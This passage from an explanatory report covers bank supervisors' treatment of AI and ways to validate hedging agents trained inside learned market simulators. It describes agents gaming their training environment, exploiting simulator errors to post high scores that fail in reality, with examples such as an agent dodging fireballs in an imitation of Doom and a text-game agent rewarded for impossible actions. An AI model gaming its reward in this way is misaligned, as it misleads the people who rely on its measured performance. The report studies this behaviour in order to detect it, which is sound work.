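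### The OCC's framework for examiners

Meanwhile, the OCC, acting alone, released *Super Intelligence* (2026) on 4 November 2026. The framework is intended to help OCC examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business, including market activities. A footnote defines "Super Intelligence", a term from a recent executive order, as the technologies that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The statutory definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it includes small hedging networks as well as chatbots.

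According to another footnote, the April principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and the framework is "more applicable" to AI that is. An OCC examiner who decides that the April guidance does not cover the hedging agent can therefore use the framework. The April guidance describes sound practice for banks, while the framework is a resource for examiners. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. The framework comes with a lexicon of technical terms, but the lexicon is from one agency, so it cannot settle what the three agencies behind the April guidance meant by "agentic."

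The framework's most useful idea is that banks may classify a use of AI by its potential consequences, how much agency they transfer to the system, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Classifying systems this way avoids most of the argument about labels. A hedging network that sends its own orders would rank as high risk even if it were small, but would rank lower if a trader had to approve each trade.

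This approach fits the simulator poorly because the simulator has no authority to act. An examiner who looked only at the transfer of agency would rank its risk near the bottom. Yet if it produces too few crashes, the agent trained in it will hold too little protection against them. The OCC's list of relevant factors may cover this problem, because it includes interdependencies along with reversibility, financial impact and explainability, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But an examiner would have to trace the agent back to its training market to see the connection. The law firm also reports that data governance may extend to AI-generated data, including synthetic data, which would seem to include simulated price paths.

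The OCC distinguishes human oversight in which a person approves each output before the bank uses it ("human in the loop") from oversight in which a person watches and can intervene ("human on the loop"). The second arrangement counts only if the person has the practical ability to step in. Approving each trade in advance is feasible for a desk that rebalances once each afternoon, but would be much harder for an agent that trades every few seconds.

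The passage on model risk management is cautiously worded. In Morrison Foerster's summary, certain principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring these systems. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to the consequences of failure, how fast the system changes, whether its output varies for the same input, and whether it relies on third-party or continuously updated models. Some of these reasons are weak in the running example. The agent has fixed weights and gives repeatable answers. The simulator's output varies, but a validator can reproduce a path by reusing the same random numbers.

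### Broader definitions in Britain and Canada

British and Canadian supervisors don't require a model to produce an estimate. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, kept most of the 2011 US wording in its supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024. But its definition of a model ends with "output", which can be quantitative or qualitative and so includes both a proposed trade and a forecast.

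Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has made a similar change. The law firm Deeth Williams Wall reports that OSFI's earlier guideline covered only models that generate quantitative estimates, and that the version taking effect on 1 May 2027 applies to anything that "processes input data to generate results". A later advisory from Deeth Williams Wall (2026) quotes a definition of AI systems that expressly includes decisions. Some respondents asked for a narrower definition of a model, and OSFI replied that it had intentionally left the definition broad. A Canadian bank with the same simulator and agent would have little reason to argue about whether they were generative or agentic.

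In Canada, OSFI's *Guideline E-23* also warns that models with "dynamic self-learning and autonomous decision-making may become prevalent". AI Era's *OSFI Guideline E-23 (2027)*, a secondary summary, lists models that reset their own parameters among the AI-specific risks and reports that opaque and autonomous models call for alternative controls. This could matter even for an agent whose weights are fixed while it is in use. If the bank automatically refits its simulator every month and then retrains the agent, by December the desk is using an agent that validators did not see in January, even though nobody has changed the code. The US agencies address this only in general terms, writing that the timing of validation varies with the frequency and scope of model changes.

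If the definition of a model is broad enough to cover nearly every program that returns a result, validators may spend their time on trivial tools. A bank can limit this by adjusting the depth of review to the risk.

### Is the bank regime a template for AI?

Patrick Harker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners can use their existing tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, although recent federal guidance stopped short of rules. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* disputes the common view that the agencies' exclusion means they are stepping back. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general gave Congress this warning in September 2026 and asked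 it to move toward more oversight, the opposite direction from the banking agencies.

Hsu, the most prominent sceptic, argues that treating a system such as ChatGPT as "close enough" to a model would be a category error, like the habit before 2008 of treating every AAA-rated security as equally safe. Banks govern models, software and outside services under separate frameworks, and such a system has features of all three. In one of Hsu's examples, a high-school student gave ChatGPT $100 and full control over position sizes and orders, with instructions to earn the maximum return by the end of 2025. The portfolio was up 26.9% after two months, against 4.8% for an index of small US companies, though two months is far too short to show skill. Hsu is concerned about control, because an agent like this can browse the web, log in to a broker and trade without further human involvement, and no existing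 framework was designed for that.

Much of this criticism does not apply to a deep hedging network. Hsu argues that standard validation cannot work for generative AI because it can do far more than calculate one kind of value. The hedging network only returns holdings, and a bank can measure the results in money. The regime fits this network better than it fits the student's agent, even though both trade. Roval AI's objection about actions still applies, because a bank needs to know both whether a trade was a good hedge and whether it was authorised.

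In the 2011 guidance, supervisors asked developers to evaluate how a model's results affect other models that use them as inputs, and they asked banks to consider dependencies among models. The opinion article in American Banker about the questions the revision left unanswered understates this when it argues that the guidance governed individual models, each with an owner and a validator, whereas agents work in networks where one agent's output becomes another's input and errors spread. A simulator that supplies an agent's training data is a dependency of the kind the supervisors described, but the 2011 text gives no method for checking a model that has learned its behaviour from another.

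## Why does training an agent inside a model make validation harder?

The errors of an ordinary forecast do not depend on how the forecast is used. If a bank's volatility estimates are too high on some days and too low on others, its risk reports err in both directions, and a validator can judge the model by the typical size of its errors. In deep hedging, by contrast, each round of training changes the agent's trades to improve its score on simulated paths. A trade can improve the score because it hedges the option well or because the simulator is wrong in a way that makes the trade look good, and the score does not distinguish between the two. The agent therefore also learns trades that look good only because of the simulator's errors, so a simulator that is accurate on average can still produce a bad agent.

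### A small error in the drift

The simplest case has one asset, an index with normally distributed returns, and an agent with nothing to hedge. The drift of the index, its average return, is *μ* a year and its volatility is *σ*. The agent maximises exponential utility, a score that counts losses more heavily than gains of the same size. As Buehler and colleagues note in a 2021 paper on learned option markets, for normal returns this score is the mean profit minus half the variance times *λ*, a number that sets how strongly the agent avoids risk. Holding *a* units of the index for a year is then worth

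*aμ* − *λa*²*σ*²/2

and the best holding is *a* = *μ*/(*λσ*²).

Suppose the simulator's drift is 5%, the true drift is zero, volatility is 20% and *λ* is 2. The agent holds 0.05/(2 × 0.04) = 0.625 units. In the simulator, this position earns 3.1% on average and is worth 1.56% after the deduction for risk. In the real market, it earns nothing on average and carries the same risk, so it is worth −1.56%.

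An error of 5% is ordinary, because the standard error of an average return is the volatility divided by the square root of the number of years, or about 6.3% for ten years of data. Recording prices every minute would not reduce it, since the average return over the decade depends only on the first and last prices. Volatility is much easier to measure, and 2,500 daily returns are enough to estimate it to within about 0.3 percentage points. A simulator can therefore reproduce the size of daily moves almost perfectly and still have the wrong drift. The 5% error amounts to 0.02% a day, while typical daily moves are 1.26%, so most comparisons of simulated and real returns would not detect it.

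The effects of these errors do not cancel out across simulators. Imagine many banks, each with a simulator fitted to a different ten-year sample from a market with no drift. The errors average zero, but each agent bets in the direction of its own simulator's error, buying where the drift is too high and selling short where it is too low. Every agent therefore has a positive score in its simulator, averaging 2.5%, and a negative score in the real market, averaging −2.5%. The sizes of both scores grow with the square of the error, so agents trained in the least accurate simulators get the highest simulated scores and the lowest real ones.

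The agent can still do badly when the drift is real. If *μ* is the true drift and *T* the number of years of data, the agent's average score in the real market is (*μ*² − *σ*²/*T*)/(2*λσ*²). With a true drift of 5%, an agent trained on ten years of data would do worse on average than one that held nothing, and it would need 16 years of data to break even.

### The bet inside the hedge

A hedging agent makes the same bet on top of its hedge. In a companion paper on removing the drift, Buehler and colleagues, then at J.P. Morgan and Imperial College London, showed that with exponential utility and no trading costs the two parts simply add up:

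learned hedge = clean hedge + best strategy for an empty portfolio

The last term is a statistical arbitrage, a trading strategy with positive expected profit in a given simulator, whether or not it would be profitable in the real market. It does not depend on which options the desk has sold.

For example, an agent might hedge a one-month call with the index and the strike both at 5,000, under the same 20% volatility and mistaken drift of 5%, with profits measured as multiples of the index level. The clean hedge is the usual 0.51 units, but the agent would hold about 1.14 because it adds the 0.625 units it would hold with nothing to hedge. Over a month, the profit or loss on the extra position alone has a standard deviation of about 180 points, while the premium for the call is about 115 points.

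Several such bets look good on past prices. If an index rose for a decade, buying it looks profitable. Selling puts also looks profitable, because buyers of puts usually pay more than the average payoff. Buehler and colleagues accept that these patterns are real, but argue that a network trained on them relies too heavily on their estimated size and persistence. The simulator in the running example, fitted to data from 2010 to 2019, could easily contain both patterns.

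The formula suggests a test in which validators train the same kind of agent in the same simulator, with the same trading costs but no options contract to hedge. If the simulator offers no statistical arbitrage, the best strategy is to do nothing, which scores zero. If the agent trades and scores above zero on fresh paths, the simulator contains a bet that a hedging agent could also learn, and validators can identify the bet from the agent's holdings. A score of zero is weaker evidence, because an agent with a small network or a short training run may have missed the bet. The test covers only profitable bets, so validators need other tests of whether the simulated market resembles the real one.

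Developers can also use the empty-portfolio agent to correct the simulated paths. They give each path a new weight proportional to *e* to the power of −*λ* times the agent's profit on that path, so the more the bet made on a path, the less that path counts. In the simple example, a path on which the index gains 20% in a year gets a weight of 0.80, and one on which it loses 20% gets 1.32. With these weights, the average return is zero and the volatility is still 20%. Developers then train the hedging agent on the weighted paths.

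This reweighting is a change of probability measure. When trading is costly, it leaves some drift in place, but never more than the cost of trading on it. Among the weightings that meet this condition, the method picks the one closest to the original simulator, as measured by relative entropy. It needs only sampled paths, so the simulator can be a neural network or an equation, as long as it doesn't generate riskless profits.

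Buehler and colleagues first tried the method on a simple statistical simulator of the EURO STOXX 50, a European share index, and its options. They then trained a second agent on the weighted paths, again starting with an empty portfolio but with trading costs doubled. Its gains clustered tightly around zero, though the higher costs made the test easier to pass.

In their next experiment the simulator was a generative adversarial network. The agents traded the index and two ordinary calls to hedge a digital call, an option that pays a fixed sum if the index ends above the strike. One agent trained on the original paths and another on the weighted ones. When the researchers ran both on the original paths, the second agent had fewer extreme results. After they subtracted the empty-portfolio strategy from the first agent's trades, the two sets of results matched, as the formula predicts. They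 then shifted the probabilities of the paths slightly, in directions unfavourable to the first agent. Its results became much worse, while the second agent's hardly changed.

This is good evidence that the first agent had learned a bet, because subtracting the bet removed the difference. It is weaker evidence about losses in a real market, since every path came from the simulator and the researchers chose shifts that would hurt the first agent.

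If options really are expensive on average, an agent trained without drift never learns this and may buy too many as hedges. Reweighting also cannot add a fall like that of March 2020 if the simulator never produces one.

Over long paths, the weights can also become so uneven that a few paths dominate the training. *Risk-Neutral Market Simulation* (Wiese and Murray, 2022) avoids this by reweighting one day at a time and then training a second simulator that has no drift from the start. A bank that did this would have two simulators to validate.

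### How the risk measure changes the bet

Developers can also suppress the bet through the agent's risk measure. François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, trained agents to hedge a three-month call in a market model fitted to the S&P 500 from 2016 to 2020. They kept the estimated drift of 0.06% a day (about 15% a year) and varied the share of outcomes that counted towards the agent's score.

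Agents that minimised the average loss in the worst 5%, 10% or 15% of outcomes hedged, and their holdings had rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 with those of a delta hedge. For agents that considered the worst half of outcomes or more, the correlation was about −0.27, so they had largely stopped hedging. These agents earned on average 1.37 more than the delta hedge, on an option priced at 3.16, but risked much larger extreme losses. A strict risk measure helps, but it makes the agent depend more on the simulator's rarest paths, which are based on the least data.

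François and colleagues add that removing formal statistical arbitrage may not be enough, because the agent that considered the worst half speculated without quite meeting their definition of such arbitrage. This matters less if developers remove the whole drift, since no strategy then has a positive expected profit. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) applies a similar check to agents that hedge with an option and finds no speculative component. A learned hedge can evidently avoid speculation, but a validator has to check whether it does.

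### How small errors grow

Researchers outside finance call this problem model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing world models, defines it as an agent finding places where the model is wrong and using them to get high returns that do not carry over to the real environment.

The idea predates its name, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces related ideas to 1990s work on control and robotics, including the problem of controllers that work in simulation but fail on a physical robot. In a well-known 2018 example with a learned world model, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The agent had to dodge fireballs, and it found ways of moving that kept the imitation's monsters from firing. This did not work in the actual game. Making the imitation more random reduced the problem.

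*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also contains a general proof. The paper calls a world model exploitable if one strategy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The proof applies when the agent can adjust its strategy gradually in every direction, and it excludes models in which all strategies are equally good. Under these conditions, unless the model ranks every pair of strategies as reality does, some small change of strategy improves the result in the model and worsens it in reality. This holds even among strategies that are close to the best. A simplified model therefore cannot miss some differences between strategies without also reversing some rankings.

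Such a reversal may be too small to matter. Its possible size depends on *δ*, the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability of any event in the next step. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the agent looks about *H* steps ahead, the model's estimate of the difference in total reward between two strategies can be wrong by at most roughly *H*²*δ* in either direction. Looking ten times further ahead raises this limit 100-fold, because more reward is at stake and early errors lead to situations in which further errors follow.

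The drift example shows that a small error one day ahead does not guarantee a good strategy over a month. A drift that is wrong by 5% a year changes the probability of any event on the next day by at most 0.6 percentage points. Over a 30-day horizon, the exact formula allows a disagreement of 4.6, out of a maximum total reward of 30. This is a worst case over all possible tasks, and the proof covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, so the 4.6 is not a forecast of a hedging desk's losses.

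Experiments from 2026 show agents exploiting, or beginning to exploit, errors in a world model. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), a world model imitated a text adventure game, and the agent tried to dance in a closet. The model returned a message that dancing was impossible there but still awarded ten points, so the agent tried singing next. *WoVR* (2026) describes a similar problem with robots. Over long simulated runs, errors built up until the world model showed failed tasks as successful, and training on such runs rewards the actions that lead to false success. The study's remedy is to start simulated runs close to the decisive moments of a task, which leaves fewer steps for errors to accumulate.

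Agents do not always exploit the model they train in. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted and actual returns on one simulated control task and finds only small differences, probably because the agent looks just a few steps ahead and plans again at every step. *World Models* (2026), a survey, also lists short simulated runs as a common remedy. It concludes that the value of a world model depends on the learning method built on it, so a validator cannot approve a simulator once for every use.

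Developers cannot train a hedging agent only on short runs, because the option pays off at the end of the month. They could partly copy the robot researchers by starting some paths from real market conditions a few days before expiry.

### Training for the worst case

Robust training exposes the agent to a range of possible markets and scores it by its result in the worst one. In the simple example, suppose developers allow for an error of up to *k* in the drift. If the agent buys, the worst case is a drift *k* below the estimate. It therefore holds (*μ* − *k*)/(*λσ*²), or nothing if *k* exceeds *μ*.

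| Allowance for error (*k*) | Units held | Value if the true drift is 0% | Value if the true drift is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.625 | −1.56% | 1.56% |
| 3% | 0.25 | −0.25% | 1.00% |
| 6.3% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

An allowance of one standard error removes the bet completely, along with any real gain from it. A hedging desk should accept that, but a trading agent would no longer have a purpose.

Pessimistic training penalises the agent for entering situations where the simulator's predictions are uncertain. MOReL, a method from 2020, ends the simulated run in a penalised state once the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. Somebody has to choose that threshold. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of world models for robots, points out that a strict threshold discards useful simulated experience, while a loose one admits states the model cannot predict. This is awkward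 for hedging because crashes are among the conditions with the least data, and that is when the desk most needs a well-trained agent.

Ma and Huang (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, applied robust training to market impact, the effect of an agent's own trades on prices. They trained agents on a year of past prices, which the agents' trades could not affect, and tested them on prices from June to December 2022 with simulated impact. Standard robust training treats a price rise and a price fall after a purchase as equally plausible. Ma and Huang adjusted the range of plausible price changes to reflect that buying tends to push prices up and selling to push them down.

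On Microsoft shares, the ordinary agent lost 23.5% at an annual rate, the standard robust agent lost 15.1%, and the version with directional impact gained 24.4%. On Meta shares, the ordinary agent gained 44.8% and the directional agent gained 90.8%, but the standard robust agent lost 5.7% because guarding against implausible price moves had made it too cautious. In a separate test with several assets, market impact hurt the ordinary agent more as trades grew larger, while the directional agent's results stayed stable.

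These results cover only six months, and the market impact was simulated. On SPY, an S&P 500 index fund, the directional agent had a lower Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) than a simple momentum rule that follows recent price moves, 1.60 against 1.69. Ma and Huang acknowledge that their method can still produce an overly cautious agent.

*Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines robust training with a learned simulator. The simulator is a generative adversarial network that produces market data that depend on 46 economic indicators, such as interest rates. A second agent, the adversary, learns to alter the indicators to cause the trading agent the largest losses. The trading agent does not see the alterations and has to infer the state of the economy from market data.

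The researchers tested the method on nine exchange-traded funds from 2021 to 2024. It had the highest annual return on seven and the second highest on the other two. On SPY it returned 12.3% a year, compared with 7.9% for a standard trading agent and 7.2% for a version with random disturbances instead of an adversary. It beat the random version on all nine funds, which suggests that searching for bad cases helped more than varied data alone.

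The method took about 22 hours of training per fund, and it adds an adversary to the simulator and agent that validators have to check. A rival method, in which the adversary disturbs the agent's observations without a market simulator, made the agent too cautious on a gold fund. That agent returned 1.4% a year, against 5.4% for the standard agent, although its largest fall from a peak was only 2.8%, against 12.8%. An adversary that works through a simulator is limited to the markets that the simulator can generate. Neither this study nor Ma and Huang's tested a hedging agent.

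### How much of this did the supervisors foresee?

Supervisors wrote the 2011 guidance with human users in mind, but several of their remarks also apply to training, including the warning about misuse in the FDIC's copy. If a simulator built for risk reports has an error of 0.02% a day in the drift, the error hardly changes a one-day value-at-risk, but it can determine what an agent buys if a desk later trains one there. The supervisors wanted decision makers to understand a model's limitations and stay within them. A training algorithm doesn't understand those limitations, so developers have to build them into the simulator or the score.

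The supervisors also recommended "informed conservatism" in a model's inputs, design or outputs, but not as an excuse to avoid improving the model. Robust training is a form of this, but a simpler safety margin can backfire. If a cautious developer makes the simulated index more volatile than the simulated option prices imply, buying options becomes profitable in the simulator, and the agent will learn to buy them whether or not the desk needs them. Adding a margin to a forecast of losses avoids this problem. A bank that adjusts its simulator for safety would then have to repeat the empty-portfolio test.

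The supervisors' most relevant remark is that users may wrongly believe model risk is low because the results of model-based decisions look favourable. This mistake is more dangerous with a trained agent, since a larger error in the simulator can produce a better simulated result. Validators should therefore treat an unusually good result as a reason to look for an error. The supervisors did not go that far. They described a bias in how people judge a model, but training can build the model's errors into the agent's trades before anyone judges the model.

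In the 2026 revision, the FDIC and the other agencies kept the warning about misuse but dropped the remarks on conservatism and on favourable results. They do note that business managers may question a model's methods or assumptions, "particularly when the outcomes are unexpected". But when an agent beats the textbook hedge in simulation, the desk gets the result it hoped for, so its managers may see no reason to question the model.

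## How can a validator test the learned market simulator?

Validators can start with conceptual soundness, the first element of validation in the 2011 guidance. A learned simulator has little theory to review, so most of the work is testing its training data and output. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort.

### The training data

In the running example, the training data match the desk's products but contain no crash as fast as the one in early 2020. If the bank expects the agent to hedge through a crash that fast, the data fail the test.

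Even without a crash, a simulator's score can depend heavily on the test period. Merchant and colleagues trained one network from ten random starting points and scored it in ten months on short-term forecasts of returns, volatility and bid-ask spreads. The month accounted for at least 97% of the variation in scores on all three tasks. A simulator that does well on one recent year may just have been tested on an easy year. The researchers therefore tested on 32 months scattered between 2008 and 2025, training each time on only the six months before. They also rebuilt the list of shares every month from the previous month's trading, so that companies that later failed stayed in the sample. When the training data were five years older, the volatility forecasts lost about 20% of their accuracy.

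Validators can also test the simulator on an instrument left out of its training data. Wang, Bacalum and colleagues (*FlowLOB*, 2026) trained a simulator of order books, the lists of outstanding offers to buy and sell, on several Hong Kong shares. Its output was also realistic for a share that was not in the training data. This is encouraging for a desk that adds new products, but a new share on the same exchange is a much smaller change than a new kind of market.

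### Riskless profit

Option prices constrain one another. With the index at 5,000 and volatility at 17.5%, Black-Scholes prices one-month calls with strikes of 4,900, 5,000 and 5,100 at about 158, 101 and 60 points. Suppose a simulator priced the middle call at 110 instead. An agent could sell two middle calls for 220 points and buy one of each of the others for a total of 218. The agent would keep the 2-point difference and could never lose, because the position would pay between 0 and 100 points at expiry.

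A program can check every generated set of option prices for arbitrage. No option should have a negative price, a longer-dated call should not be cheaper than a comparable shorter-dated one, and a call should not cost more than the average of the two calls at equally spaced strikes on either side. Any violation larger than the trading costs is a failure, because the agent is likely to find it during training.

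Wiese and Murray prevent such violations by design. Their network generates discrete local volatilities, non-negative numbers that always convert to consistent option prices. The prices cover strikes from 70% to 130% of the index level. A call with a strike 20% above the index leaves that range if the index falls by more than about 8% in a day, and the simulator must then fill in its price using a fixed rule. Validators should look closely at the edges of this range, since an agent reaches them in a crash. Finding no violations does not rule out statistical arbitrage, so validators also need the empty-portfolio test.

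### Overall and conditional distributions

Next, validators compare the simulator's output with market data from a period that its developers did not use. In real markets, extreme returns are far more common than under a normal distribution (fat tails), and volatile days tend to follow volatile days.

Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues (2026) ran a fairly thorough comparison of this kind in *TradeFM*. The TradeFM model, built at J.P. Morgan, has 524 million parameters and generates buy and sell orders one at a time, much as a language model generates words. It learned from data on more than 9,000 US shares, and a separate program matches its orders and works out the price. The researchers tested it on nine shares, from rarely to heavily traded, in nine months of 2025 that came after the training data. For each share and month, they generated ten runs of 1,024 events.

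TradeFM's simulated data was compared with real data using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For returns over ten seconds, TradeFM's distance from the real data was 0.013, against 0.039 for a compound Hawkes process, a classical model in which each order makes further orders more likely. But the Hawkes process was slightly better on bid-ask spreads, at 0.218 against TradeFM's 0.238, and that result may matter more for an agent that pays the spread on every trade. The runs also covered only 1,024 events, which take two to five minutes in a heavily traded share, so the test provides no evidence about a one-month hedge.

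A simulator can match every overall distribution and still be wrong in the conditions that matter. For example, it might produce the right number of wide spreads, but in calm markets instead of volatile ones. *LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark for order-book simulators, tests for this by sorting the data into ten groups by one statistic, such as volatility, and comparing the distribution of another, such as the spread, within each group. It also trains a second network to tell real order books from generated ones. On Alphabet shares, that network scored 0.83 against the best simulator, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All the simulators in the benchmark became less realistic the longer they ran.

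These benchmarks test one share at a time, so a bank would have to add its own test of how assets move together in stressed markets. The hedging desk mainly needs to know how far option prices rise when the index falls sharply. The worst 1% of days in a ten-year sample is only 25 days, so a validator can catch only large errors.

Good results on one kind of test are also a poor guide to results on others. Merchant and colleagues ranked 19 networks on forecasting and, separately, on how well they captured relationships between firms, trading days and industries. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.19).

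### Extreme starting states

Held-out data often lack the conditions a validator worries about most, so the validator has to start the simulator in those conditions. For the desk, one example might be an index that has fallen 30% in a month, with volatility at 80%. In the simulated weeks that follow, volatility should stay high and large moves in both directions should be common. A simulator that returns to calm within a day or two fails the test. In January 2020 the bank could have compared the results with the autumn of 2008, which was outside its training data.

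Data preparation can hide extremes before training begins. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues sort the size, price and timing of each order into 16 bins, with everything above the 99th percentile in a catch-all bin. This works for ordinary trading, but the network cannot tell how far above the 99th percentile an order's size is.

Some simulated markets cannot produce certain price paths. Niu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models*, tested this on five markets, each with ten language-model agents trading a Chinese sector index over 51 days of 2023. Each morning they gave the agents a reference level. In one set of runs it was the index's real closing level for that day, and in the other it was the mirror image, so that a 3% gain since the start became a 3% loss. They scored how closely the simulated price followed the reference path, from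 0 to 1.

The average score was 0.894 in the best configuration, but 0.358 when all the agents were technical traders, who trade on price patterns. The gap between the real and mirrored runs also showed built-in bias. It was 0.042 when agents started with 70% of their money in shares and 0.228 when they started with 30%, perhaps because short selling was not allowed and agents with few shares had little to sell.

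The method needs only the simulator's inputs and outputs, so a bank could use it on a vendor's product. Niu and colleagues show why a score needs a baseline. A flat line scored 0.610 against the real path, and a simulated market with no announcement scored almost the same, so a score of 0.6 is no evidence of realism. A high score does not prove realism either, because the agents may be repeating the number they were given. A simulator of a share index should also not treat a path and its mirror image exactly alike, since real falls are usually more volatile than rises.

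### Comparison with classical models

The obvious benchmark for the hedging desk is the Heston model fitted to the same data. If the learned simulator reproduces the quantities the agent depends on no better than the Heston model does, the bank has little reason to accept a model that is harder to inspect.

Even very simple baselines can be hard to beat. Merchant and colleagues tested 14 self-supervised methods, which learn from market data without a specific forecasting target. None predicted changes in the bid-ask spread better than a network with random weights in which only a simple forecasting layer on top was trained.

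Even if the learned simulator outperforms the other model, both may share a fault. For example, two models fitted to data from the same calm decade can make very similar predictions about crashes and both be wrong.

### The agent's own orders

The hardest thing to test is how simulated prices respond to the agent's trades. Historical data show prices without the agent's orders, and nobody can rerun a past day with those orders added. Replaying recorded orders does not solve this, because they cannot react to the agent's trades. In *JaxMARL-HFT*, Mohl, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents against a replay of 2024 orders in Amazon shares. An agent with a fixed number of shares to trade cut its costs by up to a fifth of a cent per share compared with a standard schedule of equal trades. In a live market, the saving might be smaller or might not exist.

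Researchers can still compare a simulator with averages from real markets. Large investors usually split an order into many small ones, and studies of such orders find that the price moves on average by about

price move = *Y* × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

with *Y* around 0.5. If daily volatility is 1.26%, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.06%. An order four times as large moves it only twice as far. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) recovered this square-root law by grouping public trades in EuroStoxx futures into artificial large orders, so a bank may be able to build a reference without records of its clients' orders.

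*LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked five neural order-book simulators against the law. The simulators had learned from eight US shares between 2022 and 2025, and the test covered five shares in January 2026. In each run the researchers inserted 100 small orders, either all buys or all sells, and they used both kinds of run so that any general drift in the price cancelled out. They then repeated the runs with the orders hidden from the network. The hidden orders still used up shares on offer, but the simulated traders could not react to them, so the difference between the two sets of runs showed how much of the price move came from a learned reaction.

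All five simulators had learned to react to orders. On every share, the price moved at least three times as far when the network was given the orders. But the reaction was wrong in size and shape. The exponent ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, compared with 0.5 in the square-root law. One simulator had an exponent of 0.93 on AMD shares, which means an order four times as large moves the price 3.6 times as far. *Y* was between 2.2 and 8.6 on AMD, and between 12 and 50 on Electronic Arts, the only one of the five shares missing from the training data. Real prices also reverse about a third of the move soon after the order ends, but the simulated prices showed no credible recovery. An agent trained in such a market would probably trade too little, and would get no benefit there from pausing to let the price recover.

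Prices in the simulators also drifted, and an agent could learn to bet on that drift. With no orders inserted, the AMD price moved by an average of between +9 and −251 ticks (cents) per run, depending on the simulator.

A simulator's realism did not reliably predict how closely it followed the square-root law. Nigmatulin and colleagues ranked simulators by a LOB-Bench realism score and by closeness to the law. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.54 on Alphabet shares and −0.71 on Microsoft shares.

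Other simulators have come closer to the square-root law. *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* (2025), which adds neural networks to a classical order-book model, reports an exponent of 0.55 for orders split into ten parts, but without a run in which the orders are hidden, it is hard to know how much of the impact comes from other traders' reactions. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II* (2025) reproduces the law in an artificial market built from theory, so a classical model may be the better choice where impact matters most. In a much weaker test, Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues flooded one share with extra orders in ten runs and found that the price moved in the right direction.

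Matching the law is also limited evidence, because the law describes averages over many orders. A simulator could match it and still understate the cost of buying options in a panic.

The simulator in the running example ignores price impact, which is reasonable only for small trades. The square-root law implies that an order of about 0.025% of a day's volume moves the price by 0.01%, which equals the cost Colombi and colleagues assumed for trading the index. For larger orders, the desk should not rely on the agent's simulated costs.

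### Rank agreement

All of these tests compare the simulator with the market, but the desk uses the simulator to decide which agent is better, and training consists of many such decisions. The most important test is therefore whether agents that rank higher in the simulator also rank higher on real data withheld from both the agents and the simulator. A simulator with a drift error of 0.02% a day could pass most realism tests and still rank a reckless agent first, while one that overstates the cost of every hedge by 20% would do badly on realism tests but could still rank agents correctly.

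Validators need a set of agents that differ in ways that matter, such as risk measure, assumed trading costs or length of training. The set should include a textbook hedge and at least one agent that the validators expect to perform badly. The table shows a small example with invented numbers. Each loss is the average of the worst 5% of results, in index points, so lower is better.

| Agent | Loss in simulator | Rank | Loss on held-out data | Rank |
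|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 1 | 74 | 5 |
| B | 45 | 2 | 58 | 1 |
| C | 47 | 3 | 60 | 2 |
| D | 52 | 4 | 63 | 3 |
| E | 55 | 5 | 69 | 4 |
| F (delta hedge) | 70 | 6 | 80 | 6 |

The usual summary is Spearman's rank correlation, 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks and *n* is the number of agents. Here Σ*d*² is 20, so the correlation is 0.43. This is inconclusive because randomly ordering six agents would give a correlation at least as high about one time in five.

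The individual ranks are more informative than the correlation. Without agent A, the two rankings agree perfectly. But A is the agent the bank would have chosen, and on real data its loss is 16 points worse than B's. A validator would expect this pattern if A had exploited an error in the simulator, so they should find out what A does differently. They should also report, alongside the correlation, how much worse the simulator's top-ranked agent does on real data than the best agent.

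The real results are noisy, and four years of one-month hedges provide only 48 that do not overlap. Validators can remove some of the noise by comparing each agent with the delta hedge over the same dates. Merchant and colleagues similarly subtract the untrained network's score in each month. They also tried 2,448 ways of turning forecasts into a portfolio, and these choices affected the Sharpe ratio more than the choice of network did. Validators should therefore keep position limits, trading times and cost assumptions the same for every agent.

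A validator can also save copies of one agent at several stages of training and score each copy in the simulator and on real data. If the simulated scores keep improving while the real-data scores get worse, the agent has probably begun to exploit errors in the simulator.

The rank-agreement test has two weaknesses. Once developers have used a period to choose between simulators, data from that period no longer count as held-out. The test can also overstate the performance of an agent that places large orders, because recorded prices do not respond to those orders. It therefore cannot replace the test of market impact.

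### Can benchmarking stand in for theory?

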